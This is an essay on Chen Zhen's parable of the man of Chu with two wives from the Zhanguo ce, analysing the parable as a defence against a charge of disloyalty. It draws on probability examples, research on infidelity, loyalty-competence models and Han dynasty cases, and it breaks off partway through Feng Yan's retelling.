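# The Man of Chu with Two Wives: Chen Zhen's Parable of Loyalty

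## The story and the accusation it answered

The man of Chu with two wives is a parable about loyalty in the *Zhanguo ce* ("Stratagems of the Warring States"), a collection of political anecdotes and speeches that the Han dynasty scholar Liu Xiang edited in the 1st century BCE. In the later 4th century BCE, the adviser Chen Zhen tells it to the king of Qin after a rival at court accuses Chen of reporting Qin's affairs to the enemy state of Chu. In the story, a man tries to seduce another man's two wives. The elder rebukes him and the younger gives in. When the husband dies, the seducer wants to marry the elder.

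The parable and the accusation have the same structure, so the same terms can describe both. The *principal* is the person who receives another's service and depends on it. This is the husband in the story and the king of Qin at court. The *agent* is the person who serves, so each wife is an agent, as is Chen Zhen. A *disloyal overture* is an outsider's offer or request that the agent can accept only by betraying the current principal. The seducer makes one to each wife, and Zhang Yi, the accuser, in effect alleges that Chen Zhen had accepted one from Chu.

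### Qin, Chu and the men who moved between them

In the Warring States period (5th to 3rd century BCE), a handful of kingdoms fought over what is now northern and central China. Qin, in the west, conquered the last of the others in 221 BCE. Chu, in the south, was one of the few states large enough to resist it. Their courts hired persuaders, advisers who travelled from ruler to ruler and made their living by argument. Much of their advice concerned whether the other states should combine against Qin or make separate peace with it. A persuader who had just left a rival's court brought useful knowledge, but his new ruler might wonder whether he was still writing to people there.

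Zhang Yi was the great advocate of separate peace with Qin, but Chen Zhen is harder to classify. Sima Qian, who wrote the *Shiji* ("Records of the Grand Historian") around 100 BCE, included a sketch of Chen Zhen in his biography of Zhang Yi. Nambu (2024) uses it to trace Chen Zhen's career in *戦国遊説の士の弁論術としての比喩表現*, an article on the persuaders' use of figurative speech. Both men served King Huiwen of Qin and competed for his favour. In 328 BCE the king made Zhang Yi chancellor, and Chen Zhen left for Chu. By Sima Qian's account, Chen Zhen did the state of Qi a favour in 323 while serving as an envoy of Qin. By 313 he was at the Chu court, where he warned King Huai against Zhang Yi's offer of six hundred *li* of land if Chu would break with its ally Qi. The king ignored him and ended the alliance, and Zhang Yi then claimed he had promised only six *li*.

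Other anecdotes in the *Zhanguo ce* place Chen Zhen at the courts of both Qin and Chu. In the Chinese Text Project's *秦攻陉*, he tells the king of Qin that if Qin keeps attacking the state of Han after Han has ceded territory, the eastern states will stop ceding any. In the Chinese Text Project's *楚杜赫說楚王以取趙*, he advises the king of Chu, who is about to give a man named Du He a high rank before sending him to win over the state of Zhao. Chen Zhen suggests withholding the rank until Du He succeeds. Du He angrily refuses to go, and Chen Zhen concludes that Du He could never have succeeded.

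An accusation like Zhang Yi's could get a man killed. About a century later the philosopher Han Fei, a prince of Han, came to the same court. According to Sima Qian's history (*史記*, in Project Gutenberg's Chinese text), two ministers argued that Han Fei would always work for Han in the end and that sending him home after keeping him for a while would cause trouble, so he should be executed under some law. The king agreed, one of the ministers sent poison, and the royal pardon came too late. Han Fei had himself described the outsider's position in a story about a rich man whose wall collapses in the rain. Both his son and an old neighbour warn him of thieves, and when thieves come, the family admires the son's good sense but suspects the neighbour.

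### The record

Liu Xiang compiled the *Zhanguo ce* from several damaged collections in the imperial library, and the text suffered further damage afterwards. *題戰國策*, a note by the Song dynasty editor Wang Jue, describes how he compared copies in the capital in 1067 and managed to correct six or seven errors in every ten. Wang found the speeches full of deceit and concerned mainly with advantage, but thought they roughly showed how states rose and fell over two centuries. *戰國策校注序*, the preface to Bao Biao's annotated edition of 1147, classes the book as history and as a source that Sima Qian relied on. Bao also complains of added words, missing words and passages out of order.

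Modern scholars are warier, and many read the book as a handbook of rhetoric. The Warring States Project classes both the *Zhanguo ce* and the *Shiji* as Han dynasty texts in its introduction to the period, and it warns that writers often added new material to older works to make their own ideas seem ancient. Even Su Qin, the most famous persuader, may be largely a literary creation. Saitō (2020), in *蘇秦列傳の成立*, reports that the French sinologist Maspero considered every deed credited to Su Qin pure fantasy.

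Chen Zhen's rivalry with Zhang Yi may well be real, but the dialogue is less credible, since it includes, word for word, what Zhang Yi told the king when Chen Zhen was out of the room. It is safest to read the speeches as compositions that show how a clever man might talk his way out of such a charge, and the defence can be judged on its merits even if no one ever made it.

### The hearing

Chen Zhen leaves Chu and returns to Qin. Zhang Yi tells the king that Chen Zhen, while serving as the king's minister, constantly sent news of the country's affairs to Chu. Zhang Yi refuses to work with such a man and urges the king to send him away, and to have him killed if he goes to Chu. The king replies that Chen Zhen would not dare go there, but he summons him, asks where he would like to go, and offers to provide the carriage.

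Chen Zhen says that he would like to go to Chu.

The king takes this as a confession. He says bitterly that Zhang Yi had predicted Chen Zhen would go to Chu, and asks where else he could go. Chen Zhen answers that he chose Chu deliberately, to go along with the plans of the king and Zhang Yi and to show that he had never been loyal to Chu. He then tells the story.

A man of Chu had two wives. Another man tried to seduce the elder, and she rebuked him. He then tried the younger, and she complied. The husband died not long afterwards, and a friend asked the seducer which of the two he would marry. He chose the elder. This puzzled the friend, because she had rejected him and the younger had not. The seducer explained that he had wanted the women to comply while they lived in another man's house. He said of his own wife, in the sinologist J. I. Crump's translation, "I should wish her to rebuke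 another such as I".

The Chinese is shorter and rougher. The verb for the man's approach is *tiao* (誂), to entice, and the younger wife's response is *xu* (許), to consent. The elder wife's response is *li* (詈), which "rebuke" translates too politely. *一種特殊的語言文化現象* (Song Yunshan, 2017), a study of abusive language, cites the ancient dictionary *Shuowen jiezi*, which explains *li* as *ma* (罵), to scold or curse. The seducer uses the same verb in his answer, saying literally that he would want her to "curse people for me". Crump's "another such as I" brings out the man's self-knowledge, while the original makes the cursing a service that a wife performs for her husband.

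Chen Zhen then turns to his own case. He says that the present king of Chu is an enlightened ruler and his minister Zhao Yang a virtuous man. If Chen Zhen had improperly sent them news of another state's affairs while serving as its official, the king would not now take him on and Zhao Yang would refuse to work with him. Chen Zhen borrows that last phrase from his accuser, Zhang Yi, who had just told the king that he would not work with a traitor, and credits Zhao Yang with the same scruple.

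### Does the defence work?

As an argument it runs:

1. If Chen Zhen had betrayed Qin to Chu, the king of Chu and Zhao Yang would not employ him.
2. Chen Zhen is going to Chu.
3. So Chen Zhen did not betray Qin to Chu.

Chen Zhen's stated wish to go to Chu does not prove his innocence. It would clear him if Chu actually employed him, but he has told the king of Qin only where he wants to go, and Chu might turn him away. One could argue that the choice itself is evidence, because he knows whether he leaked secrets and how Chu regards people who do, and he would hardly pick a place where he had no prospects. But so far he has only stated that choice, and if stating it is enough for an acquittal, a guilty man has every reason to do the same.

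Chen Zhen showed nerve in saying this. Zhang Yi had asked the king to kill him if he went to Chu, and Chen Zhen's remark about falling in with their plans suggests that he had guessed as much. But a guilty man would have run much the same risk as an innocent one, so his nerve is weak evidence of loyalty. A real test would have been to send him off in the carriage and wait for news of an appointment. The king would then have lost the minister whose loyalty he wanted to know about, and he would have learned the answer too late to use it.

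The claim about how Chu would treat a traitor depends on Chu having a careful king and a scrupulous minister. A laxer court might well reward an informer, out of gratitude or to encourage others. This is presumably why Chen Zhen praises both the king and the minister, though it is odd for a man accused of favouring Chu to do so in front of the king of Qin.

More seriously, the parable does not cover one kind of traitor. The younger wife belonged to her husband's household and betrayed it to an outsider. Suppose instead that Chen Zhen had been Chu's man from the beginning and had entered Qin's service to report home. He would then have been serving Chu faithfully by sending it Qin's secrets, and its king would have had no more reason to distrust him than a husband has to distrust a wife who deceived someone else for his sake. Such a spy could find employment in Chu and still have done everything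 that Zhang Yi alleged. This reading of the accusation is not far-fetched, since Chen Zhen had just come from Chu.

Chen Zhen's defence does a good deal of damage to the case against him, though it does not prove him innocent. Zhang Yi had set things up so that naming Chu would amount to confessing, but he produces no letter or witness in the episode, so the destination is the only evidence the king can see for himself. Chen Zhen gives the king a reason to read that evidence the other way, because a court has some reason not to want a man it knows betrayed his last master, and a welcome in Chu would therefore, if anything, count in his favour. The spy objection keeps this from being strong evidence, but the destination is no longer proof of guilt, and without it the charge rests on a rival's word. The defence also gives the king a selfish reason to be lenient, since it would be foolish to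 drive out a man whom an able neighbouring ruler would be glad to have.

### The other answer

When Chen Zhen has left, Zhang Yi comes in and asks where Chen Zhen is going. The king calls him "the world's greatest debater" and repeats what he said, but oddly not the story of the two wives.

In the king's account, Chen Zhen admitted that he was bound for Chu and added that any man in the street knew it. He said that Wu Zixu was loyal to his lord, and every ruler wanted him for a minister. (Wu Zixu had fled Chu and served the king of Wu, who eventually ordered him to kill himself.) Xiaoji was devoted to his parents, and everyone wanted him for a son. A servant who finds a buyer in the same lane must be a good one, because the neighbours know what they are getting, and a divorced woman who remarries in her own village must have been a good wife. Chen Zhen argued that Chu would not want him if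 he had been disloyal to the king, and that a loyal man who was thrown out anyway would have nowhere to go but Chu. The king accepted this and treated him well.

In these comparisons, as in the parable, we judge an agent by who wants the agent next and what that person knows. The comparisons are more reproachful because the blame falls on the principal who discards good servants. But the servant and the divorced wife have only a record of good conduct, and nobody tempts them. The parable adds a man who tempts both wives to be disloyal and later judges them, knowing firsthand how each responded.

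The episode probably combines two answers to the same accusation that were already in circulation. In the interview as narrated, Chen Zhen tells the story of the two wives, but in the king's report of it he cites Wu Zixu instead. A neighbouring anecdote in the *Zhanguo ce* and chapter 70 of the *Shiji*, the biography of Zhang Yi, both give the comparisons without the two wives. In the *Shiji*, the complaint is that Chen Zhen travels between the two courts with rich gifts, and that Chu has grown friendlier to him but not to Qin. Asked whether he means to leave for Chu, he says yes and brings up Wu Zixu, the servant and the divorced wife, with the filial Zeng Shen in place of Xiaoji.

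It is hard to say which version came first. Nambu follows the common view that the two books draw on a shared stock of anecdotes, which the *Zhanguo ce* tends to preserve in older form and Sima Qian tends to embellish, so Sima Qian may have cut the wives from the story. It seems likelier that he worked from a version without them, since the *Zhanguo ce* contains such a version. Either way, the story of the wives was still known in the 1st century CE, when the official Feng Yan retold it.

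Sima Qian writes that about a year later the king of Qin made Zhang Yi chancellor, and Chen Zhen fled to Chu after all. Chu employed him but did not think much of him at first. By his own reasoning, that appointment was the missing evidence of his innocence, but it came only after he had left Qin.

### A debater's parable

Chen Zhen often argued this way. He told his best-known story to Zhao Yang, the same man whose scruples he cites in his defence. Zhao Yang had beaten the state of Wei and taken eight cities, and was about to march on Qi. Chen Zhen asked what rank such victories earned in Chu, and established that only one office was higher and that the king would not appoint two men to it. He then told of some retainers in Chu who agreed that whoever first drew a snake on the ground should have a cup of wine. The man who finished first began adding feet to his snake, and another man finished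 and took the cup, on the grounds that snakes have no feet. Zhao Yang withdrew his army. On another occasion, speaking for Chu, Chen Zhen advised the king of Qin to treat the war between Qi and Chu like a fight between two tigers, and to wait until one was dead and the other wounded. This advice helped Chu because Qin would not attack it from behind while waiting.

Nambu points out that the snake story restates the listener's own position so that he can see it easily, and that the listener, by accepting the advice, brings about what the speaker wanted from the start. The story of the two wives works the same way, except that Chen Zhen is now arguing on his own behalf. The king of Qin agrees to a sensible principle about whom one should want in one's house, and by agreeing he drops the charge.

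Historians have also tried to use the story as evidence of marriage customs in Chu. Song Gongwen (1994), in *论先秦时期原始婚姻形态在楚国的遗存*, a study of archaic marriage forms surviving in Chu, notes that the text calls both women *qi* (妻), the word for a full wife, used mainly among commoners. A wealthy man of the time might have a wife and several concubines, but having two full wives broke the rules of inheritance, and a law code from the state of Wei punished it with death. Song finds only one other hint of the practice in Chu and concludes that if it existed, it was exceptional. Yao (2005), in *周代男性多偶婚制之析論*, likewise finds that Zhou dynasty custom allowed a man only one principal wife at a time, and that most commoners could afford no more than one wife.

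The parable is therefore weak evidence about households in Chu. Chen Zhen set the snake-drawing contest there too, and "a man of Chu" may be just a way of starting a story. He also had a good reason to invent the second wife. The two women have equal standing and share the same home, husband and seducer, so apart from their ages, the main difference between them is the answer each one gave.

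## Why the seducer marries the woman who refused him

The friend in the story favors the younger wife because of what she did for the seducer, but the seducer chooses by how each woman would act as his own wife. He wants the women to act in his interest throughout, though his position changes when the husband dies. While the husband lived, the elder wife's habit of driving off seducers was an obstacle to him. Once he marries her, the same habit protects him from other men.

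The seducer has already benefited from the younger wife's consent, and he keeps that benefit whichever woman he marries. If he marries her, he also takes on a wife who is willing to betray her husband, and from then on only other men can benefit from that willingness. A ruler who has obtained a rival state's secrets from one of its ministers is in much the same position. He keeps the secrets whether or not he gives the informer a post, and he can pay the man without trusting him.

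The seducer also knows more than his rivals could, because he approached both wives himself. An ordinary suitor would see two respectable widows, and if the affair stayed secret, even the husband may have died without knowing which wife had been faithful. The seducer could not easily share this knowledge, since anyone he told would have to trust a man who seduces other men's wives.

### From one answer to a disposition

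The seducer still has to infer a lasting trait from a single answer. Here, an agent is *steadfast* if she nearly always refuses disloyal overtures and *pliable* if she often accepts them. In an invented example, half of all agents are steadfast and refuse 95% of overtures, while the other half are pliable and refuse 30%.

Suppose 1,000 agents receive one overture each. Of the 500 steadfast agents, 475 refuse and 25 accept. Of the 500 pliable agents, 150 refuse and 350 accept. An agent who has refused once therefore has a 475/625, or 76%, chance of being steadfast, while one who has accepted has a 25/375, or about 7%, chance. To predict an agent's next answer, we weight the two types' refusal rates by these probabilities. After a refusal, for example, the chance of another is 0.76 × 95% + 0.24 × 30%, or about 79%.

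| What the seducer has seen | Chance that she is steadfast | Chance that she refuses the next overture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 63% |
| One refusal | 76% | 79% |
| One acceptance | 7% | 34% |

If ten other men later approach his wife, the seducer should expect about two betrayals if he marries the elder woman, who refused him, and between six and seven if he marries the younger, who accepted. The elder is clearly the better choice, though she may still betray him.

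In this example, an acceptance is also stronger evidence than a refusal. Pliable agents accept 14 times as often as steadfast ones (70% against 5%), while steadfast agents refuse only about three times as often as pliable ones. The seducer therefore has better grounds for avoiding the younger wife than for trusting the elder. How far he can trust the elder also depends on how common steadfast agents are. If only one agent in ten is steadfast, a refusal raises the probability that she is steadfast from 10% to just 26%, so she is still more likely to be pliable.

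### Other reasons for a refusal

Perhaps the elder wife disliked this man. Suppose he is unappealing enough that pliable women refuse him 60% of the time. Her refusal then raises the probability that she is steadfast to only 61%. The younger wife accepted him, so he did not repel everyone, but the elder may have had different tastes. A second refusal of the same man may show only that she still dislikes him, so an overture from a different man would be more informative. With the original numbers, a woman who refuses two men for unrelated reasons has a 91% probability of being steadfast.

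The way she refused helps a little here. She cursed him, whereas a woman who merely found him unattractive could have made an excuse. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, a review of research on how people predict one another's cooperation, covers the related hypothesis that people who punish selfishness may thereby signal that they are not selfish themselves. But a woman might also curse a man because she hates him, and then he would be a fool to marry her. She might turn every other man away and still make his home miserable, or she might be glad of a chance to betray him. The seducer could reply that he wants loyalty and can do without affection, that she may have hated the attack on her marriage more than she hated him, and that she is free to turn him down. The story ends before she answers his proposal. If she accepted, that would be some evidence that she could live with him, though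 weaker evidence if a widow had few other ways to support herself.

A harder problem is that her loyalty may have been to her dead husband in particular. If she refused because she loved or feared him, her refusal may predict nothing about her next marriage. The seducer needs her to be loyal to whoever is her husband, as an official may be loyal to his office under one ruler after another. Nothing in the story settles which kind of loyalty she had. The best reply is that both women had the same husband, so his merits alone do not explain why one refused and the other consented, unless he treated them differently. A woman so devoted to her first husband that she would not remarry would rule herself out, like the loyalists in later Chinese history who would not serve a second master.

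The value of a refusal as evidence of loyalty also depends on the size of the temptation. Almost anyone can resist a small bribe, so refusing one does little to show who is loyal. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied *Golden Balls*, a game show in which a contestant can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. Contestants cooperated less when the stakes were higher, whether in absolute terms or relative to what they might have expected. The seducer can judge the temptation better than most employers can, because he knows how strong his overture was and that it won over the younger wife. He still does not know whether the older wife would have refused a richer man.

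All these objections assume that the elder answered without thinking about how her answer would look. But if pliable agents know that principals reward refusal, they might refuse too, say 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, 475 steadfast and 450 pliable ones would then refuse. A refusal would raise the chance that an agent is steadfast from 50% to only 51%, so the test would do little to identify the steadfast. An acceptance would still lower that chance to 33%.

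This objection has little force against the elder wife. Her husband was alive, she had no reason to expect him to die soon, and a man seeking an affair did not look like a future husband who would reward her for cursing him. The objection matters much more at a court where everyone has heard the parable. A minister who knows that rulers admire such refusals can refuse a modest offer, make sure people hear of it, and wait for a better one. The ruler still benefits, because ministers who hope for a reward will behave well while they think it is in reach. In the example, an agent who has refused once will refuse again 93% of the time if the pliable still refuse in hope of a reward. If the next overture is secret and the pliable go back to refusing 30% of the time, the figure falls to 63%, about what the ruler would have expected without a test.

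### Does betrayal predict betrayal?

The younger wife has a defence too. She may have consented because she loved the seducer in particular, in which case she might be faithful once married to him. Psychologists have studied people in roughly her position in research on "mate poaching", or luring someone away from an existing partner.

Foster, Jonason and colleagues (2014), in *What do you get when you make somebody else's partner your own?*, compared people whose current partner had lured them from someone else with people whose relationships had begun in other ways. According to Jarrett (2014), in *The psychology of "mate poaching"*, one sample of 138 people, with an average age of 20, answered four surveys over nine weeks, a second sample of 140 answered six surveys over ten weeks, and a third of 219 answered questions about their personalities, attitudes and relationships. Between 10%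 and 30% of participants had left someone else for their current partner. On average, these people were less committed and less satisfied than the others, paid more attention to possible alternatives, and were unfaithful more often. Their commitment and satisfaction also declined over the course of the study in the first sample, but not in the second.

This weakens the younger wife's defence. If people in her position had mostly acted out of a special love for the new partner, we would expect them to be at least as committed as anyone else. Foster and colleagues also found that a general willingness to have sex outside a committed relationship accounted for a large part of the link, which fits a lasting disposition better than a passion for one person. But these are averages over young people in fairly short relationships, and some participants may well have been in love.

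Later surveys support this. Belu and O'Sullivan surveyed 660 adults for *Why Find My Own When I Can Take Yours?* (2018) and found less trust and commitment, more jealousy and more infidelity in relationships that began with poaching. People who had been lured away reported less commitment than those who had lured them. In *Once a Poacher Always a Poacher?* (2019), a survey of 653 adults aged 25 to 40, those whose current relationship began with poaching also had a longer history of such relationships. The elder wife could use that finding against the seducer, who wants a spouse with a record of respecting marriages but has no such record himself.

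Unlike the work above, a 2017 study by Kayla Knopp and colleagues followed the same people from one partner to the next. Scott Stanley, one of the researchers, describes it in the Institute for Family Studies' *Cheating Then and Again*. They surveyed 1,294 Americans aged 18 to 34 in serious but unmarried relationships every four to six months for five years. During that time, 484 of them left one relationship and entered another. Of those who reported having sex with someone else during the first relationship, 45% reported doing so again in the second, 2.5 times the 18% rate among those who had been faithful in the first. The popular claim that cheaters are three times as likely to cheat again refers to odds adjusted for age, gender, race and social class.

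So past infidelity was a useful warning, but slightly more than half of the people who had been unfaithful did not report it again. The researchers also found that people who knew their first partner had cheated were twice as likely to have a second partner who cheated. Stanley thinks some people are more likely than others to choose partners who cheat. A betrayal may therefore partly reflect how the betrayed person chooses, and a principal who has been betrayed several times might look at how he hires.

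The study's faithful group includes people who never had an opportunity to cheat. The elder wife had one and refused it, so her record is probably better evidence of loyalty than theirs.

*Infidelity conduct and desire* (Rodas, Abad and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of 200 adults in Ecuador, found that a history of infidelity was the best predictor of unfaithful conduct, with a standardised coefficient of 0.55. Scores on five broad personality traits added less than one percentage point to the variance explained. This is weaker evidence than it looks that what people have done is a better guide than any description of their character, because participants reported in the same sitting whether they had ever been unfaithful and how often they behaved unfaithfully. The two questions overlap, so the answers were bound to agree to some extent.

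None of these studies can show how a minister will behave. They rely on what volunteers in modern relationships chose to admit, whereas a minister who sells secrets risks execution for money, rank or a cause. Circumstances also matter. Belu and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Predictors of infidelity among couples*, list relationship quality and opportunities for an affair alongside personality. Similarly, a minister who betrayed a cruel or failing ruler might serve a better one honestly.

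*Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) comes closest to connecting loyalty in marriage with loyalty in office. It uses customer records that became public after a 2015 hack of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. According to UT News' *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*, the researchers looked for police officers, financial advisers, white-collar criminals and senior executives among the users. Financial advisers with a record of misconduct were twice as likely as others to have used the site, as were people whom the American securities regulator had accused of white-collar offences. This suggests that dishonesty carries over from private life to work. It is weaker evidence about betraying an employer to a rival, because an adviser who cheats clients may still be loyal to the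 firm.

### When the loyal agent is the less able one

The two wives differ in loyalty, and nobody in the story mentions whether one runs a household better. A ruler choosing ministers usually has to weigh ability as well. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that ability can itself make a minister dangerous. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

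In the model, an enemy of the ruler may tempt the vizier, or chief minister, to change sides. The vizier gains from treason if the enemy is strong enough to win, but is ruined otherwise. An able vizier is better at judging whether the enemy will win, so he can betray the ruler when betrayal will succeed. A dull vizier cannot tell, and he may stay loyal because treason looks like a bad gamble.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. The vizier gains 1 unit by joining a strong enemy, loses 2 by joining a weak one, and gains nothing by staying loyal. If he cannot tell strong from weak, he expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 from treason, so he refuses every offer. Now suppose he judges the enemy's strength correctly with probability *p*. When he believes the enemy is strong, he expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) from joining, which is positive only if *p*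 is above two-thirds. A vizier who is right 60% of the time therefore never betrays the ruler. A vizier who is right 90% of the time joins nine out of ten strong enemies, so the ruler falls in 45% of the cases where an enemy makes an offer. The ruler should hire the abler man only if his better government is worth that risk.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two authors, calls it a "toy model", good for showing roughly how something works but often impractical for precise forecasts. Even so, it challenges the seducer's inference from refusal to loyalty. The vizier in the example is neither steadfast nor pliable by disposition, and calculates whether to accept each offer. If he is a poor judge, he refuses every offer, and his record looks just like a steadfast agent's. The ruler can rely on him only until he becomes a better judge or someone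 convinces him that the enemy will win. If he is a good judge, he will also have refused some offers, all from enemies he thought would lose. A clever minister's refusal is therefore the strongest evidence of loyalty when the outsider looked likely to succeed.

Later models give the minister more choices. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are developing one in which the agent can try to become the principal by staging a coup, so he can betray the ruler even when no outsider tempts him. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), the subordinate has work such as running economic policy, but he also repeatedly chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of survival. Zakharov connects the trade-off between loyalty and competence to what subordinates could do elsewhere. An able man can usually find another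 master, so he has less to lose if this one falls. Chen Zhen offered his prospects in Chu as a sign of his honesty, but the same prospects would have made him less dependent on the king of Qin.

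## Two Han emperors and the men who had served their rivals

The winner of a civil war is in something like the seducer's position. The loser's officers need a new master, and the winner may know from experience which of them resisted him and which gave in. Two emperors of the Han dynasty had to choose among such men. Liu Bang, whom historians usually call Emperor Gaozu, founded the dynasty after defeating his rival Xiang Yu in 202 BCE. Guangwu restored it in 25 CE, after a usurper had interrupted its rule.

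### Ji Bu and Lord Ding

Chapter 100 of Sima Qian's *Shiji* tells of two of Xiang Yu's officers. One of them, Ji Bu, had put Liu Bang in serious danger several times. After defeating Xiang Yu, Liu Bang offered a thousand in gold for Ji Bu and threatened to destroy the family of anyone who hid him. Ji Bu's host shaved Ji Bu's head, put an iron collar on him and sold him, along with several dozen slaves, to Zhu Jia, a man famous for protecting fugitives. Zhu Jia guessed whom he had bought. He told his son to share his meals with the new slave, then took a carriage to Luoyang to see Xiahou Ying, one of Liu Bang's old companions.

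Zhu Jia argued that every subject works for his own lord, so Ji Bu had only been doing his job. He asked whether the emperor meant to kill everyone who had served Xiang Yu. Liu Bang had just won the empire, he said, and hunting one man over a private grudge would make him look small. It would also drive a man of Ji Bu's ability to the Xiongnu in the north or to Yue in the south, and so strengthen an enemy. Zhu Jia cited Wu Zixu, the exile from Chu whom Chen Zhen had also used as an example. Wu Zixu had come back with a foreign army and whipped the tomb of the king who had wronged him. Xiahou Ying waited for a good moment and repeated these arguments to Liu Bang, who pardoned Ji Bu and made him a palace attendant.

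The appointment turned out well. Under the next emperor, Ji Bu rose to a senior command. When a general boasted that he could overrun the Xiongnu with 100,000 men, Ji Bu told the court that the general deserved to be beheaded. People in Chu said that one promise from Ji Bu was worth more than a hundred catties of gold.

Lord Ding was a maternal relative of Ji Bu. In 205 BCE Xiang Yu routed Liu Bang near Pengcheng. According to The Historian's Hut, he killed so many of Liu Bang's men that the bodies reportedly blocked the river. Lord Ding's troops caught up with Liu Bang as he fled west. Sima Qian writes that they were already fighting hand to hand when Liu Bang turned and asked whether two worthy men had to make trouble for each other, and that Lord Ding then led his men away.

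After the war Lord Ding came to pay his respects to Liu Bang. Liu Bang paraded him before the army and declared that he had been disloyal as Xiang Yu's minister and had made Xiang Yu lose the empire. Liu Bang then beheaded him, saying this would keep later ministers from imitating Lord Ding.

### What the execution was for

Lord Ding resembles the younger wife, because Liu Bang himself had made the disloyal overture and Lord Ding had accepted it. Ji Bu fits the role of the elder wife less well. Sima Qian records no overture for him to refuse, so his hard fighting shows zeal and skill, and only indirectly that he would have turned down an offer. When Zhu Jia pleaded for Ji Bu, he appealed to fairness, to the emperor's reputation and to the danger of driving an able man abroad, not to Ji Bu's trustworthiness as a servant.

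The parable also does not fully explain Lord Ding's death. The seducer does not marry the younger wife, but he does her no harm. If Liu Bang had only wanted servants he could trust, he could have thanked Lord Ding and sent him home. Dismissal would have protected the emperor from anything Lord Ding might do at court just as well as killing him did. The execution made sense as a warning to others, which is how Liu Bang explained it.

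Sima Guang, the 11th-century historian who wrote the *Zizhi tongjian*, gave the classic defence of that warning. He noted that Liu Bang had taken in many runaways and turncoats during his rise to power, and asked why only Lord Ding should die for disloyalty. He answered that the situation had changed. While several contenders were fighting, nobody had a settled lord, and it was right to accept whoever came. Once Liu Bang was emperor, everyone was his subject, and ministers who saw treachery rewarded would look for ways to profit from it themselves. Sima Guang believed that executing Lord Ding frightened millions of others out of disloyalty.

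The argument depends on how Liu Bang's position changed between 205, when he needed traitors among Xiang Yu's men, and 202, when he had to worry about traitors among his own. But if Xiang Yu's officers had known in 205 what would happen to Lord Ding, an officer with Liu Bang at his mercy would have had nothing to gain by letting him go. The officer might be punished if Xiang Yu won and would be beheaded if Liu Bang won, so the sensible course would have been to capture Liu Bang. The policy made Liu Bang safer as emperor, but it would very likely have kept him from becoming emperor if Xiang Yu's officers had known of it in 205.

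It would also teach future enemy officers to avoid secret favours and either fight on or change sides openly. The Historian's Hut suggests that Lord Ding might have fared better had he joined Liu Bang during the war, and the careers of several defectors support this. (A defector is someone who leaves one master for a rival, whether or not he betrayed the first while serving him.) Han Xin left Xiang Yu and became Liu Bang's supreme general. In the *Han shu* extracts in the *Qunshu zhiyao*, a 7th-century anthology, Xiang Yu later sends an envoy to win him back. Han Xin replies that Xiang Yu never made him more than a spear-carrying attendant and ignored his plans, while Liu Bang gave him an army and shared his own clothes and food with him, and he refuses to betray that trust. Anyone who had turned Han Xin away because his first departure seemed to prove he was easily won over would have misjudged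 how he would answer the envoy, and would have lost the best general of the war.

Chen Ping had also left Xiang Yu. Liu Bang gave him 40,000 catties of gold to spread distrust in Xiang Yu's army and never asked how he spent it. In the anthology's extracts from the *Hou Han shu*, an official reminds Emperor Guangwu of this more than two centuries later.

Open defection does not explain every case, though. While serving his nephew Xiang Yu, Xiang Bo warned Liu Bang's camp of an attack and shielded Liu Bang from an assassin at a banquet. This was at least as bad as what Lord Ding did, yet Liu Bang made Xiang Bo a marquis after the war. In 197 BCE, when the general Chen Xi rebelled, Liu Bang learned that Chen Xi's officers had once been merchants, so he bribed them with gold. Many came over, evidently not deterred by Lord Ding's death, perhaps because they were paid in advance.

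The execution had equally mixed results as a warning to Liu Bang's own followers. Several of his most powerful allies later rebelled or were suspected of rebelling. In the *Han shu* extracts, one adviser explains that Qing Bu, the king of Huainan, rebelled because the court had killed Han Xin and another man of equal merit, and he expected to be next. Fear can keep a minister loyal while he believes loyalty will save him, but it gives him a reason to rebel once he stops believing that.

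### Feng Yan holds out

Wang Mang, who had usurped the Han throne, fell in 23 CE. By then rebels had enthroned Liu Xuan, a member of the Han imperial clan known as the Gengshi emperor. His kinsman Guangwu served him at first, then broke away and declared himself emperor in 25. Later that year another rebel army captured the Gengshi emperor's capital, Chang'an, and killed him.

Bao Yong and his subordinate Feng Yan were holding part of what is now Shanxi for the Gengshi emperor. Their neighbour Tian Yi submitted to Guangwu on hearing of Gengshi's defeat, and Guangwu made him governor of Shangdang. Guangwu then called on Bao Yong and Feng Yan to submit too. They refused, and Feng Yan wrote Tian Yi an angry letter. Tian Yi's reply survives in chapter 28 of the *Hou Han shu* ("Book of the Later Han"), which Fan Ye compiled in the 5th century. *Challenges in Translating Chinese Classics into English*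 (Qu, 2018) explains the reply's sarcasm. Tian Yi mocked Bao Yong and Feng Yan for taking official seals and appointing each other, and compared them to a disciple who had others pose as Confucius's ministers when he was sick, though Confucius had no ministers.

According to Bao Yong's biography, in the next chapter, he locked up Guangwu's envoy and sent a messenger to Chang'an to find out whether the Gengshi emperor was alive. Once the two men were sure Gengshi was dead, they dismissed their troops and went to Guangwu in the plain headcloths of private citizens. Guangwu resented their lateness. He was besieging the town of Huai at the time, and after Bao Yong talked its commander into opening the gates, Guangwu gave Bao Yong office but gave Feng Yan nothing.

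Bao Yong tried to console Feng Yan by saying that Gaozu had rewarded Ji Bu for his offences and punished Lord Ding for his services. They too now had an enlightened ruler, he said, so they had no reason to worry. Feng Yan answered with the story of the two wives.

### The story in Feng Yan's version

He does not mention Chen Zhen and introduces the story only with the words "there is a record". The husband is the seducer's neighbour rather than a man of Chu. For the elder wife's response, he uses *ma* (罵), the plain word for cursing, where the *Zhanguo ce* has *li*. For the younger wife's response, he uses *bao* (報), to respond or give something in return, where the *Zhanguo ce* has *xu*, to consent.

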